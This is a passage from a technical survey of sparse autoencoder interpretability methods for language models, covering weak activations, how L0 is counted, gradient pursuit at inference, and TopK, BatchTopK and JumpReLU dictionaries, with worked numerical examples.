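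Some activations that look spurious may be correct but fail the researchers' test. Bricken and colleagues checked a latent for DNA sequences against a rule that accepted only the letters A, T, C and G. Many of its weaker activations failed the rule, but in a sample of the activations that failed, all but two were on DNA, often with a space or punctuation mark that the rule did not allow.

Bricken and colleagues also divided the range from zero to each latent's maximum into 11 equal intervals. An annotator, one of the paper's authors, scored examples from each interval without knowing whether they came from a latent or a neuron. Examples from higher intervals matched the overall interpretation better than those from lower ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's direction may differ slightly from that of the feature it should represent, which would show up mainly in its weak activations.

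In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found the same decline in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the interpretation of each of four latents, chosen for their simple meanings. Strong activations matched consistently and weak ones less so. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge seemed to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They suggest several possible explanations, including that the language model represents confidence through activation strength, that related ideas activate a latent weakly, and that overlapping features interfere with one another.

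Templeton and colleagues doubt that very weak activations mean much. They report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make latents more specific without substantially increasing reconstruction error. This is compatible with the Pythia result if the very weakest activations are mostly dispensable and those just above them are not. Templeton and colleagues describe the weakest end of the range and give no threshold, whereas the Pythia cut-off removed half of all activations.

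*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum critique, argued that Anthropic's presentation of its latents hides how common weak activations are. Anthropic names a latent after its top examples and shows samples from evenly spaced activation intervals. Most of a latent's activations may lie in the lowest few of the 11 intervals, but each interval gets equal space. Deciles, which each hold a tenth of the activations, would show the weak ones in proportion.

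In the discussion that followed, one commenter agreed that top examples are not enough, but pointed out that removing weak activations raises the downstream loss less than removing strong ones. The commenter also argued against ignoring weak activations. If a later latent combines the Golden Gate latent with one for positive sentiment, a researcher who understands the Golden Gate latent only when it is strong cannot explain what the later latent does when the Golden Gate latent is weak. The critic suggested hiding activations below about half of a latent's maximum when reading a dictionary. That might make the list of active latents easier to interpret, but if the Pythia result is a guide, it would hide many activations that the language model's predictions depend on.

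Both Anthropic papers say that the strongest activations affect the language model most. For a one-layer model this follows almost directly, because each latent has a nearly linear effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues say that for larger models the argument is only heuristic. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) compares ranking latents by activation alone with ranking them by activation and gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a latent's activation changed. The two rankings pick out substantially different latents, and the paper concludes that activation alone is not a reliable sign of influence. A low cut-off can therefore delete some activations that affect the output more than their size suggests.

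### Tests from 2025

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured interpretability by activation decile. They showed an evaluator four texts on which a latent fired, from the same decile of its activations, and one on which it did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest decile than for the weakest, but even the weakest was well above chance. The most interpretable latents stayed above 75% in every decile.

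A latent's meaning shifted with activation strength. Given four texts from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, a language model identified the odd one out 51% of the time. Given four weak texts and one strong one, it succeeded about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance. The weak texts probably had too little in common for the strong one to stand out.

These were TopK dictionaries with K = 32, so the weak activations in an L1 dictionary may well be harder to interpret.

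*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) tests something close to the lowest-k rule. The researchers trained TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries with K = 128, then used them with K = 64 and K = 32, which deletes the weakest activations on each token. The number of latents that almost never fired grew as K decreased. A dictionary trained to work at every K up to 128 kept significantly more latents active. Deleting weak activations can therefore leave some latents almost never firing, because their activations are rarely among the strongest on any token.

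Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained dictionaries that set every selected latent's activation to exactly 1, so that its strength could carry no information. Most of these dictionaries were skip-transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input. The paper's motivating example was a latent that fired inside Python documentation strings in the top seven deciles of its range and in many unrelated contexts below that.

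The average latent became easier to interpret, but the downstream loss rose and some latents began to fire very often. In one layer of SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no ordinary latent fired on more than 10%. When the researchers weighted latents by how often they fired, the ordinary dictionaries scored slightly better. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these very frequent latents now carry the information that weak activations once held.

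That would fit the rise in downstream loss on Pythia-70M, since training would not push a dictionary to move information that the reconstruction did not need. The evidence is indirect, though, because setting every activation to 1 also discards the differences among strong activations. The result also differed on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, where the binary dictionaries were more interpretable even after weighting. They scored 0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two tests, although that comparison used a single training run.

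## Google DeepMind's test of replacing the encoder at inference

If weak activations come from the limits of the encoder, a dictionary should need fewer latents per token when a better method selects them. Lewis Smith tested this in April 2024, in one of the short notes that make up Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. He kept the decoders of trained dictionaries and replaced the encoders with an algorithm that finds the active latents and their activations separately for each token. He calls this inference-time optimisation.

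Google DeepMind says these preliminary notes fall short of its standard for a paper and expects some of them to be wrong. Smith later extended this note in an appendix to the Gated paper.

### Gradient pursuit

For a state vector x, with b_dec already subtracted, the task is to find

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\ \Big\|x - \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i d_i\Big\|_2^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } a_i \text{ above zero.}$$

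Finding the best set of k latents exactly could require trying every possible set, which is impractical for a dictionary with many thousands of latents. Signal processing researchers have long used greedy methods, which add one latent at a time. The simplest, matching pursuit, repeatedly picks the direction that lines up best with the residual (the part of x still unexplained) and subtracts the residual's component along it. It never revises an activation already set, which causes errors when directions overlap. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by refitting all the chosen activations after every addition, but the refitting is slow on the chips that run language models.

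Smith used gradient pursuit, a cheaper approximation to that refitting. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the residual, r = x − Σ a_i d_i. At the start, every a_i is zero and r equals x.
2. Take the inner product of r with every direction, and add the latent with the largest one to the active set.
3. For the active latents only, collect these inner products into a vector g. This is the direction in which changing the activations reduces the error fastest.
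4. Compute c = Σ g_i d_i, which is how the reconstruction would change, and add ηg to the activations.
5. Set any activation that has become negative to zero.

The step size η = (r · c)/(c · c) minimizes the error after the update, ‖r − ηc‖². After k rounds, at most k latents are active. There can be fewer because a round may pick a latent that is already in the set, though Smith says this rarely happens in practice.

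Suppose a dictionary has two latents, A with direction (1, 0) and B with direction (0.6, 0.8). The input x = (9, 4) is then 6 times A's direction plus 5 times B's.

| Round | Activation of A | Activation of B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 7.08 | 3.2 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 7.08 | 4.35 | 0.75 |

In the first round, A's value includes part of B's contribution, because the two directions overlap. Later rounds lower A and raise B towards the true values of 6 and 5. Orthogonal matching pursuit would reach those values in round 2.

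In this procedure, a latent's activation depends on what the other latents have already reconstructed, whereas an encoder computes each latent's activation from x alone. Gradient pursuit also runs for a fixed number of rounds, and each round adds the latent with the largest inner product with the residual. It would add a latent with an activation of 0.01 only if no other direction in the dictionary aligned better with the residual.

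### Dictionaries trained at a high L0

Smith's main experiment used dictionaries trained with different L1 penalties on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. He ran gradient pursuit on each decoder at a range of values of k and measured the loss recovered. Each decoder therefore gave a whole sparsity–fidelity curve, rather than the single point an ordinary dictionary gives.

Gradient pursuit recovered significantly more of the loss than the original encoders at the same L0. Smith plots the gains as curves but gives no numbers. Gradient pursuit did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so it cannot fit just any set of directions well.

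The best decoder came from a dictionary whose encoder had an L0 of 99. It beat the decoders from sparser dictionaries even when gradient pursuit could use only a few latents. With about 20 latents per token, a decoder trained at an L0 of roughly 100 recovered more of the loss than a dictionary trained to an L0 of 20. Smith found similar results at other sites and in larger models. A simpler test, which kept the encoder but zeroed all except its k largest activations, supported the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI independently reported a similar result for dictionaries trained with a low penalty.

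Smith suggests that researchers should perhaps train dictionaries at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability and reduce it afterwards. But this may leave more latents that almost never fire, as happened when other researchers cut TopK dictionaries from 128 active latents to 32.

In the Gated paper's appendix, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the result could also be an artefact of the L0 count, since weak activations raise the L0 of ReLU dictionaries. If 60 of the 99 active latents had negligible activations, the L0 = 99 dictionary would in effect have an L0 of 39, and its success at an L0 of 30 would be unsurprising.

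The comparison with gated dictionaries gives this explanation some support. Their threshold removes weak activations, and with gradient pursuit they often did best close to their training L0. The best ReLU decoder had a raw L0 several times higher than the number of latents at which it was useful. But the artefact is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Decoders trained at an L0 of about 100 also beat those trained at about 10 when gradient pursuit used 10 latents, and for the artefact alone to explain this, about nine-tenths of the activations would have to be negligible. A strong L1 penalty may also damage the decoder directions. A tolerance count for each dictionary would help separate the two effects, but neither the note nor the appendix gives one.

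### Where the two methods disagree

Smith also compared the activations that the two methods gave a single latent, chosen arbitrarily from a dictionary with an L0 of about 40, with gradient pursuit set to the same L0. The activations were highly correlated when the latent was strongly active but barely correlated when it was weakly active. He could not tell whether the weak activations were mostly noise or whether the two methods detected weak but real features differently, and a single latent is limited evidence for either explanation.

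He looked at a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability. He acknowledges that the comparison may favour gradient pursuit, because encoders often produce many small activations that "aren't very important for reconstruction or loss recovered" but inflate L0, whereas the smallest activation from gradient pursuit is often far larger. He attributes this to the limits of a linear encoder. The note reports no test of deleting these small activations to measure their importance. On Pythia-70M, deleting the weaker half of all activations raised the downstream loss.

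### An exchange about thresholds

In the comments, a reader guessed that gradient pursuit was mostly relearning the encoder, with some uninterpretable tricks at low activations that happened to improve reconstruction. The reader proposed testing this by setting every activation below a smallish threshold, perhaps 3 on the scale of Smith's plot, to zero for both methods. If the guess was right, gradient pursuit would no longer beat the encoder.

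One of the experimenters replied that the reader's prediction was wrong. The team had already tried two ways of improving the encoder. In one, the encoder picked its k largest activations and an optimiser then refitted their sizes. In the other, the team learned a rescaling of the encoder's activations to correct shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently did better than both, so the experimenter concluded that it also chooses latents better.

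The experimenter said that a threshold would make little difference to gradient pursuit, because gradient pursuit tends to give a chosen latent "quite a high weight". Encoders produce many more near-zero activations, because it is "structurally hard for them to avoid doing this". For the same reason, the experimenter doubted that an ordinary encoder's weak activations are very interesting or interpretable.

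The comparison with refitted sizes is the best evidence against the reader's guess. Both methods use the same number of latents, and keeping only the encoder's k largest activations removes its near-zero ones. Any remaining advantage must therefore come mainly from which latents are active. But the reply contains no figures, and the team did not say that it had run the threshold test itself.

The reader's test would probably still have narrowed the gap on Smith's main chart, even if it did not close it. A threshold would barely change the L0 of gradient pursuit, but it would remove many of the encoder's activations. If these matter as little as Smith believes, the loss recovered would hardly fall, and the encoder's points would move left on the chart at nearly the same height. The reply's account of near-zero activations therefore weakens the raw comparison, but not the one with refitted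 sizes.

The experimenter also conceded that gradient pursuit almost always adds latents whose directions are nearly orthogonal to those already chosen, which "does seem a little artificial". Related features often occur together in text and may have overlapping directions, so gradient pursuit could leave out latents that should be active on a token. The team had not run a blind comparison of interpretability.

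### The encoder's count and the dictionary's count

The experiment separates two quantities that raw L0 combines. One is the number of latents that a particular encoder activates per token, and the other is the smallest number of dictionary directions that can reach a given fidelity, however they are selected. Gradient pursuit gives only an upper bound on the second, because its greedy search may miss a smaller set that reaches the same fidelity.

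The L0 = 99 dictionary has an L0 of 99 with its original encoder. The same decoder has an L0 of 20 if only the encoder's 20 largest activations are kept, and at most 20 after 20 rounds of gradient pursuit. All of these are valid L0 values for the same set of directions, but they correspond to different amounts of loss recovered. An L0 for a decoder therefore means little unless it is reported with the method used to select the latents and the fidelity that method reached.

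With their own encoders, the best ReLU dictionary in the Gated paper's appendix had an L0 of about 99 and the best gated one about 20 to 30. When gradient pursuit replaced both encoders, the two decoders performed almost equally well, with a small advantage for the gated one. The gap between the encoder and gradient pursuit was also much smaller for gated dictionaries.

This suggests that much of the gated dictionaries' advantage on ordinary curves comes from the encoder. But the comparison is between the best decoders of each kind. Among decoders trained at the same low L0, the gated ones were consistently better, so the architecture does improve the decoder directions when the sparsity penalty is strong.

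Gradient pursuit does not show how many features are present, because the researcher sets k. If 40 features were present and k were 20, L0 would be at most 20.

### Later work on inference-time encoding

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features are active at once, a standard encoder cannot always recover the right activations, even where recovery is possible. Each pre-activation is a fixed weighted sum of the state vector, so the number of independent pre-activations is at most the number of dimensions. No function applied to each pre-activation separately can therefore recover every sparse combination. The proof does not show how large the error is in practice.

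In synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active, optimising the activations at inference gave the most accurate result when the researchers supplied the true dictionary. When the autoencoder also had to learn the dictionary, replacing its encoder made little difference. Later studies also found that the gain depends on the dictionary's directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that solving for each sample's activations on an autoencoder's dictionary did not meaningfully improve recovery, because the directions were wrong. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that refitting the activations improved their accuracy and the reconstruction, but the gains were limited when the dictionary was poor.

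Other researchers have dropped the learned encoder. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses matching pursuit with a dictionary made of the language model's own state vectors on particular prompts. Building the dictionary takes minutes instead of hours. ITDA damaged the model's predictions about as much as a sparse autoencoder or slightly more on Pythia models, and substantially more on Gemma 2. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds matching pursuit into the autoencoder during training. Each extra round refines the reconstruction, so a user can change L0 after training by changing the number of rounds.

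Some iterative methods leave no activation at exactly zero. O'Neill and colleagues trained one on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, with 16,896 latents and 100 optimisation steps per batch. Every latent was non-zero on every token, so raw L0 would be 16,896. Ignoring values below 0.00001 reduced it to about 18.6. Their ordinary ReLU dictionary had an L0 of 35.7 but also a lower normalised error, 0.061 against 0.070, so the iterative method's lower count does not make it better. They say they had not optimised the iterative method for an experiment of this size.

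*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of iterative inference on language models as mixed. The paper's own method, BeFOND, has no encoder and learns its dictionary along with the activations. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 524,000 latents, BeFOND matched Google's published JumpReLU dictionaries at detecting concepts. It trained on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Google's. BeFOND changes the learning rule as well as the inference, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing the encoder. It computes its latents' probabilities with a sigmoid function, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so its L0 depends entirely on the researcher's cut-off.

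## GPT-2 and GPT-4 autoencoders: keeping only the largest activations

TopK dictionaries fix the number of active latents before training, whereas gradient pursuit lets a researcher choose it afterward. TopK dictionaries also keep an ordinary single-step encoder. Gao and colleagues took the TopK idea from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Makhzani and Frey described in 2013. They trained TopK dictionaries on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and of a family of models that share GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4.

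### Selection by rank

The encoder computes every latent's pre-activation, keeps the k largest on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big).$$

Suppose k is 3 and a token has the pre-activations 5.1, 2.2, 1.9, 0.4, 0.3 and −1. TopK keeps 5.1, 2.2 and 1.9 unchanged. A ReLU would also keep 0.4 and 0.3, giving the token an L0 of 5 instead of 3. Because k sets L0 directly, the training loss needs no L1 penalty, which would push the surviving activations towards zero. The loss is only the squared reconstruction error.

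L0 can occasionally fall below k because OpenAI's code applies a ReLU after selecting the k largest pre-activations, which sets any negative ones to zero. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) therefore describes a TopK dictionary as having at most k positive activations. Gao and colleagues found that the k largest values were almost always positive for reasonable choices of k, and that adding the ReLU did not visibly change training.

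A TopK dictionary suppresses noise by ranking activations, rather than by learning a lower encoder bias as an L1 dictionary does. When Gao and colleagues removed the encoder bias, training took slightly longer but the final reconstruction error did not change. Without the bias, TopK acts purely as the moving threshold described earlier, which could be anywhere from 0.4 to just under 1.9 in the example above.

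A latent that never reaches the top k receives no training signal from the reconstruction and can stop firing permanently. Without precautions, up to 90% of the latents died this way in some of OpenAI's test runs. Gao and colleagues prevented most of these deaths with two changes. They started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, and they added a small auxiliary loss that trains the strongest dead latents (typically 512) to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, 7% were dead.

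### OpenAI's comparison of activation functions

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, gated and ProLU dictionaries. ProLU is the same function as JumpReLU. Its threshold has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one, of which they tried two versions. They trained the ProLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, which still put some pressure on activations towards zero.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" uses state vectors from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, three-quarters of the way through the model, and from five-sixths of the way through models in the GPT-4 family. It scales every vector to length one and reports normalised reconstruction error. The table lists the settings tried for the rival architectures on GPT-2 small.

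| Architecture | L1 weights tried | Learning rates tried | Passes over 6.4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Gated | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| ProLU | 6 | 3 | 6 |

With 32,768 latents, TopK dictionaries had lower error than ReLU and ProLU dictionaries at the same L0, and about the same error as gated ones. Gao and colleagues then held L0 at 128 and varied the number of latents. As the dictionaries grew, error fell faster for TopK than for ReLU, so the gap between them widened.

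On GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, TopK also had a better trade-off between downstream loss and L0 than any of the other autoencoders. At the same reconstruction error, TopK autoencoders disturbed the language model's predictions less. TopK did better on GPT-4 too, though Gao and colleagues say they are less confident in those runs.

Gao and colleagues estimated the other architectures' errors at an L0 of 128 by drawing straight lines between neighbouring dictionaries on a chart with logarithmic axes. For example, if two ReLU dictionaries had L0 values of 90 and 200 and errors of 0.20 and 0.15, the estimated ReLU error at 128 would be about 0.176. This method is reasonable when there are dictionaries on both sides of the target. One version of ProLU never exceeded an L0 of 25 on GPT-2 small, even with a small penalty, so any figure for it at 128 would be an extrapolation.

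Interpolation also matches dictionaries on raw L0, so the comparison would overstate TopK's advantage if the ReLU dictionaries had more negligible activations than the TopK dictionaries.

One of OpenAI's other tests is less exposed to this problem. Gao and colleagues measured how well the best single latent could predict the answer in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a text is in French. They used the latent's pre-activation, so it didn't matter whether the activation function would have zeroed it. TopK dictionaries generally beat ReLU dictionaries here too, which suggests that their encoder directions are better and that their lead doesn't come only from how L0 counts active latents. However, Gao and colleagues still plot these results against raw L0.

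### Explaining latents with word patterns

Gao and colleagues looked for spurious activations more directly by describing each latent with simple word patterns and checking how many of its activations the patterns covered. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), an automatic method that works as follows:

1. Take up to 16 random tokens on which the latent is active.
2. For each one, find the shortest stretch of text ending at that token that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
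3. Replace each position in that stretch with a padding token. If the latent still fires, turn that position into a wildcard.
4. Check whether the pattern depends on its position in the text.

Gao and colleagues then used the patterns to predict where the latent fires. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the patterns predict, which they estimated from up to 16 further activations. Precision is the share of predicted tokens on which the latent is active. For a latent that fires only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the pattern "any use of the word stop" would have perfect recall but poor precision.

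On GPT-2 small, explanations of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of explanations of ReLU latents, in dictionaries of the same size and similar L0. Their precision was only slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU figure. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK dictionaries have fewer spurious activations.

For a rough estimate of the share of spurious activations, suppose the patterns cover the same share of genuine activations in both dictionaries and no spurious ones. Recall is then proportional to the share of activations that are genuine. If TopK's recall were 1.5 times ReLU's, at most two-thirds of the ReLU activations would be genuine, even if every TopK activation were, so at least a third would be spurious.

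The argument's weak point is its assumption of equal coverage. N2G captures only very simple patterns, so it misses correct activations that depend on the meaning of a passage as well as spurious ones. If ReLU latents respond to more complicated features, their recall would be lower even without spurious activations. Weak activations on related concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent's activations on other San Francisco landmarks, would also lower recall.

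The test also records only whether a latent is active, as raw L0 does, so it cannot show whether the unexplained ReLU activations were weak. Gao and colleagues could have checked this by deleting the weakest ReLU activations and rerunning the test. A rise in recall to the TopK level would have linked the difference to weak activations, but they report no such run.

TopK's slightly lower precision may be a side effect of ranking. On a token with many strong features, a latent can have a clearly positive pre-activation and still miss the top k. Its activation is then zero, even though the word pattern predicts that it should fire.

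### Cutting a finished dictionary

In the 2024 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues also replaced the activation function of trained dictionaries with either TopK at a different value, k′, or a single fixed cut-off for all latents. They measured reconstruction error at each resulting L0. The 2025 conference version leaves this experiment out.

When only the k′ largest activations were kept, the error of a ReLU dictionary fell steadily as k′ rose, until every positive latent was in use. The error of a TopK dictionary fell until k′ was slightly above the training value of k, and then rose substantially. The effect on downstream loss was milder. Gao and colleagues call the rise in error a sort of overfitting to k. It probably happens because training never corrected the activations ranked below k, so including them adds values that the decoder has not learned to use.

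For a ReLU dictionary, keeping the k′ largest activations on each token gave the same curve as keeping every activation above a fixed cut-off. For a TopK dictionary, the curves matched only below the training L0. Above it, the fixed cut-off was worse.

Gao and colleagues found that it was sometimes better to train a ReLU dictionary with a low L1 penalty and then keep only its largest activations than to train one with a penalty high enough to reach the same L0. The Pythia-70M experiments with a cut-off and Google DeepMind's work with gradient pursuit gave similar evidence.

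The Gaussian example from earlier, in which each true feature has a pre-activation of 10σ, shows why this can happen.

| Training and cut-off | Spurious activations per token | A true 10σ becomes |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 8σ, no cut-off | 0.5 | 6σ |
| λ = 4σ, no cut-off | 373 | 8σ |
| λ = 4σ, activations below 2σ deleted | 0.5 | 8σ |

The first and last rows have the same L0, since both keep exactly the latents whose pre-activation exceeds 4σ. But the high penalty shrinks each true activation by 4σ, while the low penalty shrinks it by only 2σ. If 40 features are present and their directions are orthogonal, shrinkage adds 640σ² to the squared error in the first row and 160σ² in the last. A dictionary trained with a low penalty fires on more noise, but a cut-off can remove that noise afterwards, whereas it cannot undo the shrinkage from a high penalty.

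The activations that survive the cut in the last row are still 2σ too small, whereas TopK would leave them at 10σ. A cut ReLU dictionary should therefore perform better than an uncut one but worse than a TopK dictionary. Gao and colleagues compare the cut dictionaries with other ReLU dictionaries and do not claim that cutting makes them match TopK. Their refinement test is also evidence against a match, because improving the activation sizes on the same latents closed only part of the gap with TopK. That test did not include refitting the activations after a cut, though, and a ReLU dictionary trained with a low penalty, then cut and refitted, would be a fairer comparison with TopK.

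### Tokens that need fewer than k latents

TopK controls how many activations a token has, but not how large they are. Suppose k is 3 again and the pre-activations on another token are 5.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −1. TopK now keeps 5.1, 0.4 and 0.3. On the earlier token it set 0.4 and 0.3 to zero, because three other latents had larger pre-activations. L0 is 3 on both tokens, although one latent accounts for most of the total activation on the second. Gao and colleagues list the fixed L0 per token as a limitation of their method, and say it would be better to fix the average L0 instead.

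In the Gaussian example, the surplus activations would not be close to zero. If k is 30 and only 20 features are present, the other 10 activations are the largest noise values among more than 16,000 latents. These noise values average about 3.5σ, which is about a third of a true activation and more than ten times the mean spurious activation (0.28σ) of a ReLU dictionary with a bias of −3σ.

A tolerance count with ε = σ would include all 30 activations, and a share count at 99% would leave out only one or two, so neither would exclude many of the surplus ones. Real dictionaries should do better, because training penalises large errors and the encoder would learn to fill spare places with something useful. Still, a TopK dictionary's surplus activations may be fewer and larger than a ReLU dictionary's weak activations, and so harder to exclude with a small tolerance.

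Gao and colleagues found activations of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. One recurring latent responds to the first token of a text, usually with an activation between 14.6 and 14.8. But it is active on about 30% of tokens, mostly at much lower values that they could not interpret and attributed to interference. They also found pairs of frequently active latents with almost opposite directions. The less frequent latent in each pair seemed uninterpretable, and they conjecture that it cancels spurious activations of the other. If so, such a pair can use two of the k latents allowed for a token and add almost nothing to the reconstruction.

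Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, give more systematic evidence from TopK dictionaries with 8,192 latents, trained on the outputs of three image models. For each latent, they found the image category that activated it most often and calculated the share of its activations that belonged to that category, first counting all activations equally and then weighting them by strength. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the unweighted share at k = 64 was 15% and the weighted share was 23%. The weighted share was higher for all three models at every k, so weak activations belonged to a latent's main category less often than strong ones.

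The unweighted share also fell as k rose, for example from 22% at k = 32 to 10% at k = 128 for CLIP. This is what one would expect if weak activations filled the spare places that a larger k leaves. But a latent for a general concept, such as fur, correctly fires on many categories, so a low share does not prove that an activation is spurious.

### Multi-TopK and BatchTopK

Multi-TopK addresses the overfitting to k. During training, Gao and colleagues computed two reconstructions of each state vector, one from the k largest activations and one from the 4k largest, and minimised

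$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k),$$

where each term is the squared error of the corresponding reconstruction. With k = 32, for example, the second term trains the activations ranked 33rd to 128th, which ordinary TopK ignores. This was enough to prevent the error from rising at any larger k′. A fixed cut-off also became nearly as good as TopK at every L0, so a user could let the number of latents vary between tokens. In exchange, the error at k itself was slightly higher than with ordinary TopK.

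Multi-TopK makes lower-ranked activations more useful, but each token still gets exactly k latents if the user keeps the TopK function. BatchTopK removes that restriction during training. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) keep the n × k largest pre-activations in a batch of n tokens. With their batch size of 4,096 tokens and k = 32, they keep 131,072 activations, which can be spread unevenly across the tokens.

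Suppose k is 30 and a batch has two tokens, one with 20 true features and one with 40. TopK would add 10 noise activations to the first token and drop 10 true features from the second. BatchTopK would keep the 60 largest pre-activations across both tokens, which in this example are the 60 true features. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of the penalty for activating one more latent, which is separate for each token in TopK and shared across the batch in BatchTopK.

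This doesn't help if k is too high overall. With k = 40 in the same example, BatchTopK would keep 80 activations for 60 features, and the other 20 would be noise.

A BatchTopK dictionary would be awkward to use if one token's activations depended on whichever other tokens happened to be in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed cut-off, θ. They record the smallest positive activation in each of a number of batches and take the average:

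$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{f_i(x) : f_i(x) > 0,\; x \in X\}\big],$$

where X is a batch. If the smallest activations in three batches are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, θ is 1.0. From then on the dictionary works as a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent. The average L0 is close to k but no longer exactly k.

Every nonzero activation is at least as large as the cut-off θ, so a tolerance count with any ε up to θ equals raw L0. A small tolerance therefore cannot change a BatchTopK dictionary's position on the sparsity–fidelity curve. But θ is set only by the activation budget, and a larger k lowers it. A single cut-off may also treat latents unequally, since a latent whose genuine activations are all small would rarely exceed it.

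Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with k values of 16, 32 and 64, training each dictionary on a billion tokens. The number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Most tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens every text, whose state vector carries little information. TopK would have used as many latents for that marker as for any other token.

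At equal average L0, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models and damaged the models' predictions less in most settings. Compared with JumpReLU dictionaries, BatchTopK was better on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B it reconstructed the states better at every k, but its downstream loss was lower only at k = 16. The researchers matched the JumpReLU dictionaries' L0 only approximately, by adjusting the sparsity penalty. They did not assess BatchTopK's interpretability, but expected it to be similar to TopK's because the architectures are so alike.

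The gain over TopK probably comes mostly from training. Gao and colleagues found that applying a fixed cut-off to a trained TopK dictionary at test time, which lets the number of active latents vary, did no better than TopK at any L0. A decoder trained with a varying number of latents per token can learn different directions from one trained with exactly k.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now treat TopK and BatchTopK as standard. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses both as baselines for a new design, along with gated dictionaries, a ReLU variant whose penalty moves gradually from L1 towards L0 during training, and Matryoshka BatchTopK, which trains several nested dictionaries of increasing size at once. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK to avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes. Every dictionary in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses BatchTopK in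 training and a fixed threshold afterwards.

TopK dictionaries can still differ in ways that their L0 values don't show. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports two counts for these dictionaries, the number of non-zero latents before the selection and the number after it. The second is k by design, while the first shows how many latents the encoder would have activated without the selection. Jacquier and colleagues point out that ordinary TopK training leaves the unselected values unconstrained. They tried two penalties that act before the selection, an L1 penalty on only the unselected values and the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. The square of this ratio is numerical sparsity.

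Both penalties left reconstruction about as good as before, and sometimes better. The L1 penalty on unselected values raised CLIP's unweighted category share at k = 64 from 15% to 21%. The ratio penalty concentrated the activations in the top few ranks, so deleting some of the k active latents at test time increased the error less than in an ordinary TopK dictionary. At the same k, this concentration leaves raw L0 unchanged but would lower a share count.

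## Gemma 2 9B: a learned threshold for each latent

A JumpReLU dictionary learns a separate threshold for each latent during training, whereas a trained BatchTopK dictionary applies a single cut-off to all its latents. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) explains how to train these thresholds and compares the resulting dictionaries with TopK and gated ones on Gemma 2 9B.

### The function and its penalty

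JumpReLU leaves a pre-activation z unchanged if it exceeds the threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Latent i has its own positive threshold θ_i. If z_i is its pre-activation, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{z_i(x) > \theta_i\}.$$

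This is the L0 penalty from the earlier hard-thresholding calculation, so it does not cause shrinkage. The encoder and decoder weights are trained only to reduce the reconstruction error, as in a TopK dictionary, and the thresholds control sparsity.

### Training a threshold when the loss is flat

For a single token, the penalty (a count of active latents) and the reconstruction error are both flat in θ_i almost everywhere, so the loss has no useful gradient for training θ_i directly. But the average loss over all tokens changes smoothly with θ_i, because some tokens have pre-activations close to it.

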